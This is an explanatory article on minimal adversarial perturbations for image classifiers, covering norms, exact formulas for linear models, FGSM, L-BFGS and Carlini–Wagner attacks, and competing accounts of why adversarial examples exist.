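# Minimal adversarial perturbations: the smallest input change that causes any misclassification

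## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, pixel changes too faint to see make an image classifier label a photograph "ostrich" whatever it shows. A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest alteration, under a stated measure of size, that makes the classifier output a different class. Researchers call the search for it untargeted because any wrong class counts as success; in a targeted search, only one wrong class, chosen beforehand, counts. The minimal perturbation's size is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classifier's output changes. Researchers use minimal perturbations to measure how fragile a classifier is and to model an attacker who must keep changes small.

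The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on learning systems, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004–2006. Researchers evaded linear filters by obfuscating "bad" words and adding "good" ones. To keep the message readable, they changed as few words as possible, starting with those the filter gave the largest weights. Interest grew sharply after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that deep networks that classified ordinary images well misclassified copies that looked the same to a person.

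### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the input x is a vector of 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls the raw scores logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can read as probabilities. The predicted class, f(x), is the class with the highest score.

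Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 4.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "fox" and 0.5 for "lorry". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, and the prediction is "cat". The margin of cat over fox is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. Altering the picture until this margin reaches zero, with lorry still behind, makes cat and fox tie for the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, describe the classifier as dividing the input space into regions, each with a single label, with the decision boundary running between them.

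A loss is a single number that increases as the scores fit a given label less well. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability, which here is 0.39 for "cat" and 1.19 for "fox". The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Training adjusts the model's weights, whereas an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the pixels. The margin can also serve as the loss, as in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), where the loss is negative only when the classifier gets the input wrong.

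An attacker's access to the model determines whether they can compute that gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey by Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), classifies attacks by this access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and trained weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and works from its outputs, or from a similar model trained as a stand-in.

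### Four ways to measure a change

The perturbation δ is the vector added to the input x. Researchers measure its size with ℓp norms, and the four-entry vector δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) is enough to show how these norms differ.

- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

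For p of 1 or more, the general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. In a 784-pixel image, brightening one pixel by 0.5 and brightening every pixel by 0.02 are nearly equal changes under ℓ2, at 0.50 and 0.56. Under ℓ∞ the uniform change is 25 times smaller than the single-pixel change, but under ℓ1 it is about 31 times larger. A perturbation is therefore minimal only with respect to a particular norm, and its size means little unless the norm is given. According to *Wild Patterns*, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks typically blur an image by changing all its pixels slightly, while ℓ1 attacks strongly alter scattered pixels, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

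None of the norms accurately measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, and use three of them (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) because earlier work did. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that ℓ2 may not be a realistic constraint on an attacker, at least for images, but they use it because its geometry is easy to analyse.

### The definition

With these pieces the definition fits on one line:

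minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

where d is the number of input values. The first condition demands a change of class, and the second demands that the result still be an input the system could receive, in this case an image with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.

Szegedy and colleagues posed a slightly different problem. They fixed a label l in advance and looked for the shortest r, in Euclidean length, with f(x + r) = l and x + r within the valid range. They noted that several perturbations may tie for shortest and that finding even one exactly is hard in general, so they approximated one with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser. Two years later, in *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) dropped the chosen label and looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class at all. They called its length the robustness of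 the classifier at x. An attacker could find this perturbation by solving the earlier problem for every wrong label and keeping the shortest answer, but the robustness depends only on the classifier, the input and the norm. Chakraborty and colleagues adopted the same form with the norm left open. They asked for the minimum because large perturbations make the task trivial, since with no limit on size one could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a lorry.

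DeepFool and the survey both leave the valid-range condition out of the formula. This can change the result, because adding a restriction can lengthen the shortest perturbation but never shorten it. In some applications, the restrictions matter most. *Wild Patterns* gives two examples. An attacker modifying malware may have to leave existing instructions in place and only add new ones. With photographed objects, the attacker can keep the background pixels fixed by setting their upper and lower limits to their current values.

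### Different from what?

Many papers replace f(x), the class that the model currently predicts, with the true label y, and require f(x + δ) ≠ y. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for all four norms. The two conditions are identical when the model classifies x correctly. When the model misclassifies x, f(x + δ) ≠ y holds without any change, so the minimal perturbation is zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that this is the case for 20% of inputs if a classifier has 80% accuracy. Under the form with f(x), a misclassified input has a minimal perturbation greater than zero, and the change might correct the model's mistake.

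The average size of a minimal perturbation depends on whether images the model already misclassifies are counted as zeros. If 80 of 100 images need a change of length 0.5 and the model already gets the other 20 wrong, the mean is 0.5 over the correctly classified images and 0.4 over all 100. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) says that papers often leave the exact definition implicit, so a reader comparing two published averages has to check which definition each one uses.

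Another variant accounts for perturbations that also change the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, which compare the new prediction with the old prediction ("prediction change"), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance") or the true label of the altered input ("error region"). They argue for the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake.

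They compare the definitions on simple logical rules, and a toy example of this kind shows the difference. Suppose the correct answer for a three-bit input is "yes" when the first two bits are 1, but the classifier has learned to answer "yes" only when all three are. Both answer "no" at 000. Changing the prediction from there takes three flips, to 111. Causing an error takes only two, to 110, where the correct answer is "yes" but the classifier still outputs "no". If the classifier were perfect, no perturbation could cause an error, but some would still change its prediction.

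For images, the distinction usually doesn't matter. Diochnos and colleagues accept that all the definitions agree when the classifier is correct on the original image and the perturbation is too small to alter what the picture shows. The error-region definition is also hard to use because the true labels of altered inputs are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* observes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) lists Szegedy's paper and much of the later literature as using prediction change, the definition given above. However, the definitions agree only for small perturbations, and a very robust classifier may need a change large enough to alter what the picture shows before its prediction changes.

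### Why the minimum lies on the boundary

Under norms such as ℓ2, a minimal perturbation δ moves x only as far as the decision boundary, the edge of another class's region. If x + δ were well inside that region, a slightly smaller δ would still succeed, so the original would not be minimal. The new point would also be a valid input, because it lies on the straight line between x and x + δ. Under ℓ2, the minimal perturbation also meets the boundary at a right angle, because a slanted path would leave room for a shorter one. This holds if the boundary is smooth and the limits on valid inputs do not restrict the perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use this property to test attacks. The shrinking argument fails for ℓ0, because halving a perturbation does not reduce the number of pixels it changes.

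On the boundary, two classes have the same score, and the output depends on how the software breaks ties. There may then be no smallest δ that satisfies f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), because a perturbation that crosses the boundary can always be replaced by one that ends slightly closer to it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) requires only that some wrong class score at least as high as the true one, so a tie counts as success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the input just across the boundary.

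A minimal adversarial example is fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that if an attack requires no extra margin for the wrong class, a slight further change to the examples it produces may stop them from being misclassified.

### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues reported distances for several small models trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change over the 784 pixels. They gave the average distortion at which a model misclassified every training image and, for comparison, the error that random Gaussian noise caused. In the table, 100-100-10 is a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

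| Model | Training error, unaltered | Average distortion for 100% error | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network 100-100-10 | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Network 200-200-10 | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
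| Autoencoder with classifier | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The 100-100-10 network misclassified every training image under adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058. It misclassified none under noise of 0.1, which is nearly twice as large, and only one in twenty under noise of 0.3.

Geometry explains most of the gap. A distortion of 0.058 per pixel over 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 1.6 (0.058 × √784). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel is longer, about 2.8, but it is spread over 784 directions. It typically moves the image only about 0.1 along the direction to the nearest boundary, so random testing can miss a failure close to the image.

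The optimiser only approximates the minimum, so the true distances may be smaller. Two of the linear models made fewer errors under mild noise than without it, so small differences between these columns mean little. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay had the largest distance, 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of test images. On AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was only 0.0065.

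### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Imagine an input with a single value, 0.30, and a classifier whose output changes once that value passes 0.42.

The smallest change that causes a misclassification here is 0.12, ignoring the tie at the boundary. An algorithm that searches for this minimum is called a minimum-norm attack; *Security Matters* (2018), another survey, calls it a "least-cost" attack.

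Whether any change of size at most ε causes a misclassification depends on ε. For example, there may be no such change at ε = 0.10 but at least one at ε = 0.20. Algorithms that search for one within a preset ε are fixed-budget attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. Standard evaluations report this figure, according to Scionis and colleagues.

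An attacker can also look for the change within ε that produces the most confident error. If the wrong class's lead keeps growing as the value rises, then for ε = 0.20 that change raises the value by the full 0.20 to 0.50, well past the boundary. *Wild Patterns* formulates evasion this way, as maximising the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true class, within a maximum distance.

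If we know the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, we know for every ε whether a change of size at most ε can cause one. But knowing that a change of size at most 0.20 can cause a misclassification shows only that the minimum is no larger than 0.20. Finding the most confident error within a given ε also answers the question for that ε, because we can check whether the wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The size of that change does not indicate how small the minimum is.

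All of this assumes that the exact minimum is known, but attacks on deep networks rarely find it. As Scionis and colleagues stress, the distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* found that the attacks of its day sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum. An adversarial example may therefore exist within ε even when an attack fails to find one.

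## Linear classifiers, where the smallest perturbation has a formula

For a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the input values, a short formula gives the minimal perturbation exactly. Many attacks on deep networks apply this formula to a linear approximation of the network.

### Two classes

A two-class linear classifier computes a score, f(x) = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight per input value, w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a line for two input values, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general.

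Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x). Many perturbations meet this condition. Each one consists of a part along w and a part at right angles to w, and only the part along w affects the score. The other part just adds length, so the shortest perturbation lies entirely along w:

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

The smallest perturbation δ has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that x + δ is the orthogonal projection of x onto the hyperplane. This solves the problem for ℓ2 perturbations of a two-class linear model, except that x + δ lies on the boundary, where the two classes tie, and may fall outside the range of valid inputs.

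### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and score. The margin of the current class A over another class B is a linear function of the input, so the two-class formula still applies, with the weight difference v = w_B − w_A in place of w. The distance to the nearest point where the two scores are equal is the margin divided by ‖v‖₂. The input leaves A's region as soon as any other class's score reaches A's, so the length of the minimal perturbation is the smallest of these distances.

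Suppose a linear classifier puts an input with two values in class A. Its margin over B is 2, with weight difference (3, 4), and its margin over C is 1, with weight difference (1, 0). The distance to B is 2/5 = 0.4, since (3, 4) has length 5, and the distance to C is 1/1 = 1. B is therefore the nearest class, even though C has the second-highest score, and the minimal perturbation is 2 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.24, 0.32).

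*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) compares the margin to a distance and the length of the weight difference to a speed. C's score starts closer to A's than B's does, but B's score gains on A's five times as fast.

Melamed and colleagues found that the same ranking helps against deep networks. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, saves time by aiming its targeted attacks only at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The researchers instead divided each margin by the length of its gradient difference and aimed a single attack at the nine classes that ranked best on that measure. They tested five models trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Compared with AutoAttack, their method lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points and ran about five times faster, though much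 of the time saved comes from running one attack instead of four. For two photographs on which AutoAttack failed, the classes that worked ranked only 18th and 52nd by score. The small difference in accuracy suggests that such cases are rare.

### Other norms

Hölder's inequality extends the formula to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. It states that |v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Closing a margin m requires v·δ = m, so the ℓp norm of δ must be at least m / ‖v‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this bound, so the distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weight difference.

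| Size of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to B | Distance to C | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 0.4 | 1 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 1 | (2/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 0.5) |

All three perturbations close the margin of 2 exactly. For the ℓ∞ perturbation, 3 × 2/7 + 4 × 2/7 = 2. Only the largest change counts under ℓ∞, so changing every other value by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Under ℓ1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm whichever value it is applied to, so the smallest perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight.

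Hölder's inequality does not cover ℓ0. If the input values are unbounded, changing a single value whose weight differs between the two classes is enough to cause a misclassification. If they are bounded, the attacker calculates how much each value alone could reduce the margin and changes the most effective ones first, much as in the early attacks on spam filters.

Limits on valid inputs also affect the minimal perturbation under the other norms. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.8) and no value may exceed 1. The second value can rise by only 0.2, which reduces the margin over B by 0.8. The first value must then rise by 0.4 to cover the remaining 1.2. The minimal ℓ2 perturbation becomes (0.4, 0.2), and its length grows from 0.40 to about 0.45.

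### Many tiny changes add up

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks, they suspected that the networks' strong non-linearity caused them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks were too linear.

The argument starts from the precision of the input. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. But suppose an attacker changes every pixel by ε, raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁. With n pixels and an average weight magnitude of m, this equals εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

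For instance, suppose every weight has magnitude 0.1 and ε is 0.01. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.001, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit together move it by 0.78. For a typical ImageNet photograph, with 150,528 input values, the total is about 151. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the digit's score by only 0.028 (0.001 × √784).

### The fast gradient sign method

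Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into an attack on deep networks. Close to x, the loss J is approximately J(x) + δ·∇J(x), which is linear in δ. Among all changes of at most ε per pixel, the one that raises this approximation most is

δ = ε sign(∇J(x))

where sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one gradient computation.

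For a two-class linear model, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of w, so FGSM moves in the ℓ∞-minimal direction, but the attacker sets the step size ε beforehand. If A and B were the only classes in the worked example, ε = 0.1 would cut the margin from 2 to 1.3, which isn't enough to change the label. With ε = 0.5 the attack would succeed, but the change would be 75% larger than the necessary 2/7.

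With three classes, FGSM can even move in the wrong direction. The gradient of cross-entropy adds up the rivals' weight differences, each multiplied by that rival's probability. Suppose C's weight difference were (−2, 0) instead of (1, 0). C is the likelier rival, so it would dominate the first entry of the gradient, and FGSM would lower the first value while raising the second. The prediction would then change only at ε = 0.5, when C's score equals that of the predicted class, although raising both values by 2/7 would still reach B.

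Deep networks introduce another error because the gradient changes as the input changes. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call FGSM a coarse approximation of the minimal perturbation. Their attack, DeepFool, recomputes the linear approximation after each step.

FGSM was nevertheless effective in the first tests. On an ImageNet photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a deep network of the time. On the network's input scale, that is roughly the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store. The table gives the results for whole test sets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

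| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear scores) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

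The MNIST changes were far from minimal. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 7 (0.25 × √784), whereas Szegedy and colleagues had fooled small MNIST networks with perturbations of length about 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the larger change by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits.

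Several results from Goodfellow and colleagues favour the linear explanation. Maxout networks are built from linear pieces, and when they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network's scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines. An RBF network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points, was wrong about half the time, but its confidence in those errors was close to zero. Random noise was a poor substitute for FGSM in training, since networks trained with noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

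The linear view could also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model fools another. If deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

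### Does linearity make the distance small?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension because adding pixels increases the score itself as well as the change an attacker can make to it. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same.

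To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier more fragile.

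This experiment refutes the claim that high dimension alone is enough, but it covers a special case, because enlarging a digit mostly copies information that neighbouring pixels already hold. If the added pixels varied independently around zero, their contributions to the score would partly cancel. The score would then typically grow only like √n, while the change an attacker could make to it would still grow like n.

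Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image with a black right half to the boundary turned that half mid-grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. A minimal perturbation still exists, but its ℓ∞ size is 0.5, half the brightness range.

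The linear explanation is incomplete. Linearity makes the distance formula accurate, but a linear model's distance is small only if its weights are large relative to the margin.

The formula's accuracy for deep networks depends on the distance from the original image. Melamed and colleagues describe ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, as exactly linear over very short distances and highly non-linear over long ones. They found the networks nearly linear at the intermediate distances where adversarial examples lie. A linear approximation at the original image closely tracked the scores on the way to an adversarial example, although small deviations accumulated and the fit was worse for some images. Their measurements used models trained for robustness, and they cite earlier work in which forcing a network to be more linear made it more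 robust. The results may therefore overstate how linear ordinary networks are. These findings also make it harder to blame linearity itself for networks' vulnerability to small perturbations.

### Where the large weights come from

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose every image in a dataset has x₂ = 0, and a classifier uses the score x₁. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary. Changing the score to x₁ + 10x₂ leaves every prediction on the data, and therefore the accuracy, the same, because the data don't vary in the x₂ direction. But the point's distance from the boundary falls to 1/√101, or about 0.1.

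Real data vary at least a little in most directions, but the same thing can happen. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in one direction is a million times smaller than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the class of only 0.2% of the points. They attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, and showed that a heavier penalty on large weights reduced the tilt in linear classifiers. They did not show that the same mechanism operates in deep networks.

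Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these weights are often useful. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Training for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features.

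A more accurate linear classifier can be easier to fool with a small perturbation. In one example, two classes follow normal distributions. The first input value averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and varies independently of the first within each class. The second value separates the classes more reliably, although their averages differ by only 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 84% of the time, and a typical input is at distance 1 from its boundary. The most accurate classifier gives the second value 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but a typical input is only about 0.12 from its boundary.

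To test the idea on deep networks, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, since an image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, the features a person could see consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes, which overfitting alone cannot explain.

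In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for training directly against attacks. Removing non-robust features therefore helped, but gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of training against attacks.

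Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do. They repeated the relabelling experiments with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), then made adversarial examples designed not to fool other copies of the network. Training on those gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, so they carried almost no usable information. Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular set of trained weights.

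The test for a bug compares how four networks, trained identically from different random starts, respond to an image before and after the attack. If their average output barely changes, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of the network it targeted. On CIFAR-10, an attack counted as a bug if the average output changed by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes. Bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest successful perturbations may therefore often be bugs, even where larger ones exploit features. But these attacks used fixed budgets and aimed at chosen classes, so the figures do not give the share of bugs among minimal perturbations.

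Non-robust features may also be more familiar to people than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

A newer explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), is that much of the fragility comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this interference. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition. It did, but this does not establish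 that superposition causes fragility in such networks.

The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to pack together. On artificial data where the non-robust features were known in advance, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those features. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

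## Weighing perturbation size against misclassification: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

No formula gives the minimal perturbation of a deep network, so an algorithm has to search for it. Gradient descent is the natural tool, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, that it can't solve the problem directly because the constraint f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) is not differentiable. The predicted class is constant within each region and jumps at the decision boundary, so a small change to δ usually has no effect on it.

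A penalty method replaces the constraint with a second term in the objective:

minimise (size of δ) + c × (penalty)

The penalty falls smoothly as the input approaches misclassification, so its gradient can guide changes to the input. The constant c sets how much the perturbation may grow to reduce the penalty by a given amount.

### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues used this method to reach a chosen wrong label l. They minimised

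c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where r is the perturbation and m is the number of pixels. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. They used a version that accepts limits on each variable, which keeps every pixel between black and white.

One run of the optimiser gives the best r for one value of c. The attacker checks whether the network now outputs l, adjusts c and runs the optimiser again. Since c multiplies the size here, a larger c gives a shorter perturbation, and the search should end at the largest c that still produces l. (The paper asks for the "minimum c", which would make sense if c multiplied the loss.)

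Szegedy and colleagues state that the method is exact when the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Every local minimum of the objective is then a global minimum, so the optimiser finds the true minimum. No shorter perturbation can have an equal or lower loss, because its objective value would then be lower. With two classes, a tie always has a cross-entropy of ln 2, so the c that gives this loss also gives the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. The guarantee is weaker with more classes because a two-way tie can have a loss of ln 2 while a three-way tie has a loss of ln 3, so the loss no longer identifies the boundary.

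The result is only an approximation because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its input. The optimiser can stop in a local minimum, and some perturbations that are the smallest that reach a given loss may not minimise the objective for any value of c.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty method but changed the penalty, the handling of pixel limits and the optimiser. To reach a chosen class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

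‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ , −κ )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i at x + δ. To reach any class other than the current one, s, the attacker can minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Zₛ − maxᵢ≠ₛ Zᵢ , −κ )

In both forms, c multiplies the penalty, so a larger c favours misclassification over a small change, the opposite of its effect in the L-BFGS objective. For the earlier cat picture, the difference inside the penalty starts at 0.8 in the untargeted form and at 3.5 (4.0 − 0.5) if the target is "lorry".

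Carlini and Wagner tested only the targeted form. They considered an untargeted run faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. The untargeted penalty is based on whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, which may not be the class nearest to the input.

The parameter κ sets how confident the error should be. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the wrong class ties for first place, which suits a search for the minimal perturbation. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 5, so the attack produces a more confident error but needs a larger perturbation.

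To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w instead of δ. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. For example, w = 0 gives a brightness of 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The attacker can therefore use Adam, an optimiser that doesn't support limits on its variables. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam matched the results of two simpler optimisers in far fewer steps.

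Carlini and Wagner tried two other ways of keeping pixels within range. Moving pixels back into range after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping pixels inside the penalty can leave a pixel stuck outside the range, where small changes don't affect the score. With random targets on MNIST, the average perturbation length was 3.47 with the tanh substitution, 3.41 with moving pixels back and 4.11 with clipping inside the penalty.

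A binary search then looks for the smallest c that succeeds. In their tests of different penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found at any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. This comparison doesn't measure the distance to the true minimum, which every run could have missed.

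Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack restarts from random points no farther from the image than the closest adversarial example found so far. Rounding pixels to the discrete brightness values of a stored image can also undo a very small perturbation. When that happens, the attack changes one pixel at a time until the image is misclassified again.

### When c is too small or too large

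The earlier input has a single value of 0.30, and its class changes at 0.42, so the minimal change is 0.12. Suppose the current class leads its only rival by a margin of 1.2, which shrinks by 0.1 for every 0.01 added to the input. The table gives the change δ that minimises δ² + c × penalty when the penalty is cross-entropy and when it is the logit margin with κ = 0.

| c | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
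|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 (fails) | 0.05 (fails) |
| 0.024 | 0.074 (fails) | 0.12 |
| 0.048 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

When c is too small, the size term outweighs the misclassification term and the input stops short of the boundary. When c is too large, cross-entropy pushes the input past the boundary, because it keeps falling as the rival class's probability rises towards 1. The logit margin stops falling at the boundary, so its best solution stays at 0.12 however large c becomes.

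Gradient descent may still overshoot with the logit margin. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.05, the first step adds 0.5 to the input, over four times the necessary change. The penalty is then zero, so only the size term acts, and it shrinks the change by 10% per step. Once the change falls below 0.12, the penalty returns and pushes the input far past the boundary again. With a single input value, the change shrinks almost to the necessary size before this happens, and the smallest successful change is about 0.127. With thousands of pixels, the first step also determines which part of the boundary the search returns to, and a closer part may lie in another direction.

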